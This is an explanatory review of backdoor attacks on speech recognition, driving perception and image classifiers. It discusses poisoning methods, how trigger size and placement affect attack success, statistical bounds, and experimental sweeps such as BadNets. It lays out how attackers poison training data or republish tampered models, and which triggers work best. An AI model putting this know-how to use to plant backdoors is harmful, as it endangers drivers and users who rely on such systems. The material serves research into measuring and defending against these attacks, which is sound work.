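# Backdoor attacks on speech recognition and driving perception, and the effect of trigger size

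## What a backdoor is and how its effects are measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. The network gives the answers its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer that an attacker chose beforehand, called the target label. A trigger can be a patch of pixels in an image, a click in a recording or an object at the roadside. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. Speech recognition and driving perception have been studied less, although a stranger can present a trigger to the microphone or camera in these systems without touching any software.

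Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples, in which the attacker searches for a small change to the input that misleads a network that has not been tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the network itself by training it to respond to a trigger, which can be almost any pattern. The attacker can therefore choose the trigger's size, but this usually involves a trade-off, since a pattern that is easier for a network to learn may also be easier for a person to notice.

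### Two ways in

One way to plant a backdoor is to add the trigger to a small share of the training examples and change their labels to the target label. Whoever trains the network on this data unknowingly teaches it to link the trigger with that label, because training adjusts the network's weights to fit the examples, and the trigger is the only thing that always appears with the target label across the poisoned ones. The attacker needs access to the data but does not need to know the network's design, and many people handle large datasets. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, assume that an attacker can exploit driving developers' practice of paying outside firms to label data. People who inspect the examples may notice wrong labels, so some attackers leave the labels correct. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural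 Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, found that this takes more poisoned examples.

The other way to plant a backdoor is to retrain a finished model until it holds the hidden rule, then pass it on, for instance through a public repository. The attacker may not need the original training data. One such attack, which its inventors tested on face, speech and driving models, reconstructs usable training inputs from the network itself. The attacker controls every detail of the retraining, but someone still has to use the resulting model.

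### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) give a simple first case in *BadNets*, which they first presented in 2017. They imagine a user who hires an outside firm to train a network. She tests the result on images she has kept back and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a threshold. She also specifies the network's architecture, so the firm cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to encode the hidden rule in the weights.

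They began with 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is dark in every clean image, so clean images would not set off the backdoor. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong target digit. The clean network misread 0.5% of clean images, and the backdoored networks' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. When the bright pixel was present, the backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's target digit at most 0.09% of the time.

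The traffic-sign experiment is closer to a real use. Gu and colleagues trained a detector that proposes regions of a road image and then labels each one as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or nothing. They tested three triggers, each roughly the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They pasted the trigger onto the sign in the image and scaled it to the sign's size. The backdoored detectors labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the clean detector and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones.

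With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class the attack targeted, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop those averages obscure. A user who checked each class separately might well have noticed it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph is enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often.

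*BadNets* also tested whether the backdoor survives retraining for a new task. In this scenario, a user downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its early layers, and retrains the last ones on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker itself accounts for only a small part of the loss. The 25% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker amplifies the neurons that respond to the trigger. One such version scored 45.1% on triggered signs, about 25 points below the network without the backdoor, but its accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. The journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, also examined two popular model repositories and found weaknesses that would let someone replace a clean model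 with a backdoored one during download.

### Success rate, accuracy drop and poisoning rate

Most experiments on backdoors in classifiers report the same three quantities:

- Poisoning rate = m / n, where n is the number of training examples and m the number that carry the trigger.
- Attack success rate = Pr[ C(S(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]. Here x is a test input with true label y, S(x) is the same input with the trigger added, C is the backdoored model and t is the target label.
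- Clean accuracy drop = A(clean model) − A(backdoored model), where A is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The unit is percentage points.

Suppose a speech model recognizes ten command words and the attacker's target is "off". The training set has 20,000 recordings, and the attacker plants the trigger in 200 of them, a poisoning rate of 1%. The test set has 1,000 recordings, 100 of each word. A clean model gets 940 right and the backdoored model gets 935, so the clean accuracy drop is 94.0 − 93.5 = 0.5 percentage points. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 recordings of the other nine words. The backdoored model answers "off" for 855 of them, so the attack success rate is 855/900 = 95%.

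*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) includes the condition y ≠ t in its definition, which matters when success rates are low. Without it, the 100 recordings of the target word "off" count too, and a clean model that ignores the trigger and gets 94 of them right would score at least 9.4%. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a large sweep of trigger settings in image classifiers, gives a formula without the condition, and many of its weakest results on ten-class tasks are near 10%. Those results are probably best read as no effect.

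Papers also differ in how they add poisoned data, which slightly affects the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues replace clean images with poisoned ones, while Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies to the set. If 100 poisoned copies are added to 1,000 clean images, the poisoning rate is 10% when measured against the original set but 9.1% when measured against the enlarged one.

An attacker needs both a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, because either is easy to get alone. A model that always answers "off" has a success rate of 100%, but anyone who tries it once will discard it, and a model with no backdoor has unchanged clean accuracy but is no use to the attacker. Users measure accuracy on clean examples, so a backdoor that doesn't change that accuracy passes their test. The two goals also conflict. In the digit experiment of Gu and colleagues, poisoning a larger share of the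 images made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images. How high the success rate has to be depends on the setting, and for a car, a trigger that worked on one stop sign in three would already be serious.

Small drops in accuracy are hard to interpret because accuracy also varies between training runs. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) trained each of their speech models 15 times. On ten words, their smaller network averaged 90.13% accuracy without a backdoor, with a spread of about half a point between runs. With a backdoor, it averaged between 90.14% and 90.22%, a slight increase that is much smaller than the spread.

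### What the models take in and put out

A microphone records speech as a waveform, a sequence of air pressure measurements. A widely used set of spoken commands has 16,000 measurements per second. Speech classifiers usually work on a summary of the waveform. Koffas and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds that start every 10 milliseconds, then use a Fourier transform to split each window into its frequencies. The results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness.

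Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress the picture further. For each window, the software sums the energy within bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each sum and applies a discrete cosine transform, which produces a short list of numbers per window that the network takes as input.

This processing changes how much of the input a trigger affects. A one-second recording gives about 98 windows. A 20-millisecond trigger takes up 2% of the recording but touches four or five windows, because the windows overlap. Koffas and colleagues also tried triggers split into five separate pieces. A 20-millisecond trigger split into five 4-millisecond pulses touches 14 or 15 windows.

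Other attackers treat the spectrogram as an image and stamp a pattern directly onto it. Xin and colleagues object that this is difficult to do once the model is in use. A person standing near a microphone can play a sound but cannot draw directly on the spectrogram.

The simplest speech models output one word from a fixed list, and the formulas above fit them well. Others, such as OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, output free text, so the success rate also depends on how closely the text must match the attacker's target. In *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), the target is a whole phrase that Whisper should produce when it hears a certain everyday sound. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), one aim is to suppress the transcript.

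Driving systems have even more varied outputs. A sign classifier outputs a label, while an object detector outputs boxes with labels, so an attacker may want a wrong label, a misplaced box or no box at all. Some driving models output a single number, the steering wheel angle. Lane models output sets of points along each lane boundary, and *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) lists attacks that remove, straighten or rotate the predicted lanes.

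Han and colleagues measure attacks on lane detection by a rotation angle. This is the angle between two lines from the car's position, one to where the true lane leads and one to where the predicted lane leads. They think a success rate is misleading for lanes, because two attacks with the same number of predicted points that miss the true boundary can send a car in very different directions. An effective attack keeps the angle near zero on clean images and makes it as large as possible on triggered ones. For one backdoored lane model, the angle averaged 0.8° on clean images and 23.1° on triggered ones, while a clean model shown the trigger was off by 1.2°.

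An angular error has no natural threshold between success and failure. Another of the four lane-detection models was off by 2.7° on clean images before any tampering, so an error of 3° means little for that model. The points also lie in the camera image, so converting the angle to metres of road requires the camera's geometry. On the ground, a heading error of 5° moves a car about 1.75 metres sideways over 20 metres, roughly half a lane.

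### Trigger size has no common unit

Abad and colleagues give the size of a square trigger as the length of its side, which is 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height. Other papers use triggers that cover 4%, 7% or 10% of the image's area, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. A square whose side is 8% of the image's side covers 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the image, or 0.64% of its area. A patch of 4% of the area is about six times as large. Still other papers give the size in pixels, which can't be converted to either percentage without knowing the size of the image.

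| Square trigger | Share of side length | Share of area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel in a 28 × 28 image (Gu and colleagues) | 3.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 × 3 pixels in a 32 × 32 image (Li and colleagues) | 9.4% | 0.88% |
| Smallest in Abad and colleagues | 4% | 0.16% |
| Largest in Abad and colleagues | 8% | 0.64% |
| "4%" by area | 20% | 4% |
| "7%" by area | 26% | 7% |
| "10%" by area | 32% | 10% |

Abad and colleagues write that their three trigger sizes cover most of those in the literature. But their survey table lists "single pixel", 4%, 8%, 10% and 25% in one column with no unit. If the larger entries are shares of area, as some certainly are, the largest size they tested is well below them.

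In road scenes, trigger size can be measured as a share of the whole camera image or of the object the trigger sits on. A sticker covers the same share of a stop sign at any distance, but its share of the image grows as the car approaches.

For sound, the closest equivalent of a trigger's area is its duration. Koffas and colleagues test triggers lasting from 20 milliseconds to one second in one-second recordings, so the triggers fill between 2% and 100% of the recording. The clicks in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) last 220 milliseconds, which would be 22% of a one-second command and 2.2% of a ten-second sentence. Some triggers have no size. In *You Are the Trigger*, the backdoor responds to a particular person's voice, which is present in everything that person says.

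A trigger's strength is separate from its size, though weak triggers and small ones can fail in similar ways. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) treats amplitude in sound as the counterpart of transparency in images. The study of clicks uses speech-to-trigger ratios of −3, 0 and +3 decibels, so the click ranges from about twice the energy of the speech to about half. Xin and colleagues multiply the trigger's waveform by a blend ratio and add it to the speech. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the trigger's amplitude to a tenth, but its loudness relative to the speech also depends on how loud the two original recordings were.

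### Three questions about placement

Papers that report an effect of the trigger's position may be measuring any of three things. One is the effect of the trigger's position during training. The attacker can put the trigger in a fixed place, such as a corner of the image or the end of the recording, or vary its position. *Explainability Matters* (2021), a study of medical images, placed the trigger at random positions and still got success rates of at least 96%, although with a very high poisoning rate of 40%.

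A trigger that is always in the same place during training may fail when it appears elsewhere at test time. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers with a 3 × 3 patch that was always in the bottom right corner. When they moved it by two or three pixels in the test images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. This is consistent with the medical study, where the trigger appeared in many places during training. A near-perfect success rate with a fixed trigger is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work with a sticker or sound whose position nobody controls.

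A trigger's effect may also depend on whether it covers the part of the input that the model uses to classify it. The bright pixel in *BadNets* lay in an empty corner of the image. A patch in the middle of a digit image overlaps the digit, and Abad and colleagues give this overlap as the reason only their largest patches worked there. Koffas and colleagues put triggers at the beginning, middle and end of a recording partly to test the same idea, since the spoken word tends to fall in the middle. The comparison is inexact because an opaque patch replaces the pixels beneath it, while a sound is added to the speech, so even a trigger as long as the whole command doesn't necessarily hide the word.

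## What theory predicts about larger triggers

A backdoored network has to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. A larger trigger moves an input further from the clean inputs, so the network should more easily learn a separate rule for triggered inputs without changing its outputs on clean ones. Most of the theory on trigger size is a version of this idea.

### Bounds on the error of a backdoored model

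*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) treats an input as a list of numbers, such as pixel values, that belongs to class 0 or class 1. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ (the poisoning rate), adds the same trigger η, also a list of numbers, and labels the result 0. The trigger's magnitude is its length ‖η‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a patch changes k pixel values by a each, then ‖η‖ = a√k. Magnitude therefore depends on both the patch's size and its strength. Quadrupling the patch's area doubles the magnitude, and so does doubling the change to each pixel value.

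The model estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1. Its risk is the expected loss from the gap between that estimate and the correct probability. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the backdoored model's risks on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk on clean inputs.

They assume that clean examples become rarer with distance from their class average in every direction, as they do in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They also assume that the loss changes smoothly with the estimate. Unless the trigger is too short and points from one class towards the other, two bounds follow:

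- Risk on clean inputs ≤ r/(1 − ρ) + C[h/(1 − ρ)]^α
- Risk on triggered inputs ≤ r/ρ + C(h/ρ)^α

In these formulas, r is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it was trained on, and C and α are constants that depend on the loss. Both bounds fall as the trigger's magnitude ‖η‖ grows, because a larger trigger lowers h, the probability that a clean example lies more than ‖η‖/4 from its class average along the trigger's direction. If clean inputs have a Gaussian spread with standard deviation 1 in that direction, h is 32% for a trigger of magnitude 4, 4.6% for magnitude 8 and 0.3% for magnitude 12.

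At a poisoning rate of ρ = 5%, the clean bound multiplies r by 1.05, while the triggered bound multiplies it by 20 because the model has seen few triggered examples. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds that shrink as the trigger grows. Together, the bounds limit the range of possible risk, but they don't prove that every increase in trigger size lowers it.

For Gaussian data, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which clean inputs vary least. Even then, ‖η‖² has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples, because a clean model improves with more data and the attack has to match that improvement. This growth is slow. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be only about 1.4 times as long.

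If clean inputs do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. Wang and colleagues use this result to explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work. The brightness of the corner in the digit experiment of Gu and colleagues is a simple example of such a direction, because the corner is always dark in clean images.

### Checks on simulated data and images

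Wang and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated two-dimensional data, with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. Longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs was smallest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variation, at right angles to the line between the two classes.

They then trained ResNets, a common family of image networks, on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The trigger was a patch in the bottom right corner, 2 × 2 pixels for MNIST and 3 × 3 for CIFAR-10, and the poisoning rate was 5%. They kept the patch's area fixed and varied its pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

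| Pixel value of the patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, attack success rate | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, attack success rate | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

As the theory predicts, both measures rise with the pixel value, apart from one small dip. But the experiment tests only trigger strength, so the conclusion about trigger size depends on the formula a√k.

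The MNIST results also show a limitation of the theory. The corner hardly varies in clean digits, so even a trigger with a pixel value of 1 should be enough, yet that trigger worked only 72% of the time. The theorem applies as the training set grows without limit, and a real network trained on a finite set can fail to detect a change of 1 part in 255.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. A patch with value 1 is almost black, so it changes the pixels in a mid-grey corner by more than 100, which is more than a patch with value 30 would. If the patch does replace the pixels, a higher pixel value often meant a smaller change to the photograph, and the rise in attack success must have some other cause.

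### A toy case

A simple example shows why a larger trigger might help. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. The trigger raises k of the values by a each, and the attacker needs this to raise the score by S. The weights on those k values must then add up to S/a. The weights that do this with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) are all equal, at S/(ak) each. Their norm is S/(a√k), which falls as k grows.

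These weights also act on clean inputs. If the k values vary independently in clean inputs with standard deviation σ, they disturb the clean score by σS/(a√k). With S = 6, a = 1 and σ = 0.5:

- For k = 4, each weight is 1.5, the norm is 3 and the disturbance is 1.5.
- For k = 16, each weight is 0.375, the norm is 1.5 and the disturbance is 0.75.

Suppose a clean input's score is 3 points from the boundary between the classes. A Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points pushes it across about 2.3% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 0.75 points does so about 0.003% of the time. The larger trigger causes the smaller disturbance, so it does less harm to clean accuracy. It should also be easier to learn, since training usually favours small weights and each poisoned example adjusts more of the weights that respond to the trigger.

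The assumption of independent variation matters because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to brighten and darken together. If every pair of the k values has a correlation of 0.5, the disturbance is 2.37 for k = 4 and 2.19 for k = 16, so most of the benefit of size disappears. A checkerboard trigger that raises half the values and lowers the other half avoids this because the shared variation cancels out, leaving a disturbance of 1.06 for k = 4 and 0.53 for k = 16. Wang and colleagues found the same advantage in directions where clean inputs vary little. A larger plain patch may therefore gain less from its size than a larger patterned one.

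### Spare capacity

A model also needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a learning problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a model could label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is zero.

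For a linear model with d inputs whose clean data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 700 dimensions, an attacker would have at least 84 spare directions. For some linear problems in which the clean data fill the whole input space, the capacity is zero. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success depends on the model's complexity and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples. The poisoning rate can therefore be tiny if the dataset is large enough.

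This condition doesn't depend on trigger size, since a single pixel in a spare direction is enough, but size matters when the learner limits the weights. Let γ be the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean example. Manoj and Blum show that no linear model can fit all the training data with full margin if the trigger is no longer than γ, the norm of the weights cannot exceed 1/γ, and there are enough poisoned examples. The toy formula gives the same result, because moving a score from −1 to +1 requires S = 2 and so a norm of at least 2/γ, twice the limit. A small trigger would then leave training errors that the learner could notice.

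Experiments in *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) are consistent with this theory. Models learned the backdoor faster when their weights were less constrained, when more training examples were poisoned, or when the trigger was larger or more visible.

### Replacing poisoned examples with a stronger trigger

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one poisoned training example with a strong enough trigger can backdoor linear models and some neural networks, even when the attacker has not seen the other training examples. They also criticize the bounds of Wang and colleagues, which are not very informative at such low poisoning rates. When only one of n examples is poisoned, the lowest possible rate, r/ρ becomes n times r.

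For a linear classifier, this proof requires the poisoned example to be longer than nτR, where n is the number of examples, R is the maximum length of a clean input, and τ limits how closely any clean input lines up with the trigger. With n = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, that is 1,000 times the longest clean input, which no image with ordinary pixel values could reach. Much weaker examples were enough in the paper's experiments on real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the paper did not study whether a filter for unusual data would catch them. It also reports that an earlier paper, *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, proves for one classical method that a strong trigger can make up for a low poisoning rate.

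### When the trigger differs between training and use

An attacker can make the trigger as strong as they like in the training data but may have less choice at test time, when it has to be, say, a sticker on a stop sign. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's magnitude fixed at test time and varied it in training. They trained a ResNet to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with a 2 × 2 patch and a poisoning rate of 5%, and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the magnitude of the training trigger increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell.

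The toy case helps explain why an attack succeeds less often when the trigger is weaker at test time than in training. A model that has learned to raise its score by 6 for a trigger of length 1.5 raises it by only 2 for a trigger of length 0.5 in the same direction. Training with a stronger trigger lets the model fit the poisoned examples with smaller weights, so a weak trigger at test time has less effect. Experiments in *A4O* (2025) show a related effect, with the success rate falling as the tester scales the trigger down from its training magnitude. An attack that fails with a small sticker may therefore have failed because the attacker trained with a larger one, and the small sticker might have worked if it had been used in training.

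For linear models with a squared-error loss, Flynn and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the model's response per unit of trigger length, Aα/(B + Dα²), where α is now the length of the training trigger and A, B and D do not depend on it. As α grows, this response peaks and then declines. But if the attacker uses the same trigger at test time, the total shift in the score is α times the response, or Aα²/(B + Dα²), which rises with α and levels off at A/D.

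At low poisoning rates, this shift is close to a fixed ceiling multiplied by u/(1 + u), where u is proportional to ρα². Since α² = a²k for a patch, doubling the number of pixels has the same effect as doubling the poisoning rate. Suppose 4 pixels at a rate of 1% give u = 1, so the shift is half the ceiling. Either 16 pixels at 1% or 4 pixels at 4% would raise it to 80% of the ceiling, and 16 pixels at 4% would raise it to 94%. This equivalence assumes that the added pixels vary as little in clean inputs as the first ones and that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

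Flynn and colleagues attribute the rise in clean accuracy to limited data. A poisoned aeroplane image with a weak trigger looks like a mislabelled aeroplane, so training on it shifts the weights away from the real task. A strong trigger makes the image easier to tell apart from clean ones, which reduces this shift. Their networks were trained on about 9,600 images of 3,072 values each, few enough for random error in the weights to matter. A stronger signal from the real task stands out better against that error.

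Poisoning more images can still lower accuracy. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which the trigger was random noise across the whole image and the poisoned images kept their correct labels. Raising the number of poisoned images from 1,000 to 4,000 cut accuracy from 92% to 90%, or from 91% to 90% when the noise was twice as strong. For a given number of poisoned images, doubling the noise strength changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

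### Where the argument can fail

These theoretical models all assume that the trigger is added to the input, but an opaque patch replaces the pixels it covers. Where a white patch covers a white pen stroke, the pixels don't change, so they don't count towards k. A patch that hides a road sign can also make a clean model fail, and a tester who doesn't check for this may attribute errors to the backdoor that any large sticker would cause.

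A trigger may also resemble ordinary inputs. If the trigger is a yellow square and clean road scenes contain yellow squares with correct labels, those scenes weaken the link between the square and the attacker's label during training and may set off the backdoor later. Making the square larger helps the attacker only if it also makes the square look less like the ordinary ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) bases a detection method on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, which may not hold for a trigger that resembles ordinary inputs.

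The network's processing can strengthen or weaken the effect of trigger size. Many image networks pool neighbouring values, either by averaging them or by keeping the largest. Averaging over 4 × 4 pixels reduces a single changed pixel to a sixteenth of its strength but preserves a patch that fills the block. Keeping the largest value can preserve the single pixel in full, in which case changing the other fifteen adds nothing. In speech models that use MFCCs, the logarithm compresses differences in loudness, so making a loud trigger louder changes the model's input less than it changes the waveform.

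Finally, a small trigger may already succeed almost every time. The single bright pixel used by Gu and colleagues hardly ever failed, which leaves almost no room for a larger trigger to do better. If success does not rise with trigger size in such an experiment, that is not evidence that size has no effect.

### Three predictions

The theory leads to three predictions that experiments can test:

1. Attack success rises with trigger size and then levels off. To see the rise, an experiment has to include triggers small or faint enough to fail some of the time, and it has to use the same size in training and testing.
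2. Size and poisoning rate can replace each other. A larger trigger should reach a given success rate with fewer poisoned examples, so size should matter most when the poisoning rate is low. The one-for-one exchange between pixels and poisoning rate comes from a linear model, and deep networks may follow a different rate.
3. Clean accuracy does not suffer from size itself. If the poisoning rate stays fixed, accuracy on clean inputs should stay level or rise slightly as the trigger grows. A clear fall would count against the theory, unless the larger trigger also looked more like something in the clean inputs.

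## Trigger size and placement in image classifiers

Many experiments fix the trigger size and vary something else, although size is easy to vary in an image. Abad and colleagues found two earlier systematic evaluations of backdoors in image classifiers, and neither varied trigger size. Their sweep varied size, position, colour and poisoning rate together, so its results can be used to test whether attack success rises with trigger size and whether a larger trigger makes up for fewer poisoned examples. The results are less informative about clean accuracy.

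### The design of the sweep

Abad and colleagues attacked four networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. In all but AlexNet, they retrained only the last layer and the batch-normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network. Developers often adapt networks this way because it takes less data and computing power than training from scratch, but it also leaves few weights that could hold a backdoor. They used a different set-up for AlexNet, retraining its final three layers, because retraining only the last one gave an attack success rate of nearly 0%.

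They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and enlarged all the images to suit the networks.

| Dataset | Side of enlarged image | 4% trigger | 6% trigger | 8% trigger | Success rate if the trigger does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 pixels | 2.6 pixels | 3.8 pixels | 5.1 pixels | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 pixels | 5.1 pixels | 7.7 pixels | 10.2 pixels | about 10% |
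| TinyImageNet | 224 pixels | 9.0 pixels | 13.4 pixels | 17.9 pixels | about 0.5% |

The experiments used a plain square trigger in one of the four corners or in the middle of the image. It was black, white or a green picked at random to avoid extreme pixel values. Green was left out on MNIST, whose images are greyscale. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and every combination was trained five times.

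Abad and colleagues report a total of 11,120 backdoored models, including 320 for two other kinds of attack. That total seems to include green triggers on MNIST. Without those triggers, the combinations they describe come to 9,920.

### Larger triggers and more poisoned examples

Some of the attacks went from failure to success between one trigger size and the next. With a white trigger in the bottom left corner of MNIST images, AlexNet's attack success rate was about 10% at trigger sizes of 4% and 6%, so the trigger had no effect. At 8%, it reached 80%. On CIFAR-10, with a black trigger in the bottom right corner and a poisoning rate of 1%, ResNet's attack success rate rose from 40% at a trigger size of 6% to over 90% at 8%. GoogLeNet's rose from about 10% to more than 80% as a black trigger in the top right corner got larger.

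These jumps fit the prediction that success rises with size, although a patch's area grows faster than its side length. Going from 6% to 8% of the side length increases the area by 78%. On MNIST the increase may have been greater, because a patch must be a whole number of pixels wide. If the software rounded down, the patches were 2, 3 and 5 pixels wide, and the last step nearly tripled the area.

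Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size affects success more than the poisoning rate does. The comparison happens to be fair, because doubling the trigger's side from 4% to 8% quadruples its area, and raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the number of poisoned images. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, those two changes would have the same effect. In the sweep, raising the poisoning rate helped small triggers and made little difference to large ones, as the theory predicts, but equal proportional increases in area and poisoning rate did not have equal effects.

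The frozen layers may explain why, since training cannot adapt their features to the trigger. If a small patch barely changes those features, the trainable layers can learn little more from additional poisoned images. Abad and colleagues compared the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where the frozen part ends, for the same image with and without a black patch. The 8% patch changed the output differently from the 4% patch. In that setting, the larger trigger could reach a high success rate, while the smaller one never passed 20%.

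Abad and colleagues also unfroze AlexNet step by step, and the backdoor began to work once all three final layers were trainable. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant in a network trained from scratch, which is consistent with the single-pixel backdoor that Gu and colleagues planted in a digit classifier. A trigger size of 8% is therefore not a general threshold, and a developer who trains more of the network may be vulnerable to much smaller triggers.

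Of the four networks, VGG was usually the easiest to attack and AlexNet the hardest. Abad and colleagues attribute this partly to capacity, since VGG has the most neurons. But the final layers of VGG and AlexNet are very similar, and unfreezing more of AlexNet made it easier to attack without making it bigger. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also plays a part because the two networks apply it at different points, but they say they are not sure.

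Heat maps also showed which image areas most influenced each network's answer. When a black 8% trigger was in the top left corner, the heat maps for the backdoored GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG shifted towards it. AlexNet's heat map covered the whole image, which fits its low success rates.

All four networks are convolutional designs from the 2010s. Triggers may start to work at different sizes in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches before processing it, or in vision-language models.

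### Corners and the middle

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the choice of corner made no noticeable difference, but small triggers worked less well in the middle. Black or white triggers of 4% or 6% in the middle succeeded only about 10% of the time on every network except AlexNet. At 8%, success in the middle rose sharply and position mattered little.

On TinyImageNet, triggers worked best in the middle of the image, where all three colours were effective. Triggers in the corners usually had a success rate of around 0%, and the highest corner result that Abad and colleagues mention is 40%, for a green 8% trigger.

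Their explanation is that digits in MNIST and objects in CIFAR-10 are usually centred, so a patch in the middle tends to overlap the subject, while the subjects of TinyImageNet photographs are often off-centre. The theory gives a related reason. Pixels in the middle of MNIST images vary a great deal from one digit to the next, while the corners are always dark, so a small patch stands out much better in a corner. TinyImageNet photographs fill the whole frame, so a corner has no such advantage.

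This explains why the middle isn't the worst position on TinyImageNet, but not why it is the best. If the subject can be anywhere, a trigger in a corner should work about as well as one in the middle. AlexNet is also an exception on CIFAR-10, where only triggers in the middle gave high success rates. Abad and colleagues suggest that networks sometimes learn where a feature is as well as what it looks like, even though convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image. Position could then matter, but this doesn't predict which position will be best. The best position seems to depend on the dataset and the network.

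How large a trigger must be depends on its colour. Black triggers in the corners of MNIST images had low success rates because the corners are already black, while white ones worked. On CIFAR-10, with a 4% trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, GoogLeNet's success rate was about 10% for a black trigger and almost 90% for a white one. The two triggers were in different corners, but small white triggers also did better than small black ones when both were in the top right. In the GoogLeNet comparison, changing the colour helped about as much as enlarging the trigger had in the earlier GoogLeNet example. Small green triggers worked even in the middle of CIFAR-10 images, where small black and white ones had mostly failed.

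No colour was best in every case. Testing a range of trigger sizes with only one colour in one position could therefore show a sharp threshold or none, depending on the colour and position chosen.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

The other two attacks in the sweep use triggers that cover the whole image but are hard to see. SSBA uses a neural network to add a faint pattern that differs from image to image. WaNet warps the image slightly. If only area mattered, these attacks should do better than a small square.

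At a poisoning rate of 2%, SSBA and WaNet did worse than the square patch, with highest success rates of 90% and 59% compared with 99%. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50%. WaNet reached at most 12%, which is close to no effect on a ten-class task.

A faint trigger can cover far more of the image than a patch without being any stronger overall. Overall strength is roughly a√k, where a is the change to each affected pixel value and k is the number of values changed. A patch that covers 0.64% of the image and changes each pixel value in that area by 100 is therefore as strong as a change of 8 to every value in the image. The comparison with SSBA and WaNet is only approximate, because their changes vary with the image and the network has to learn something less uniform than a fixed square.

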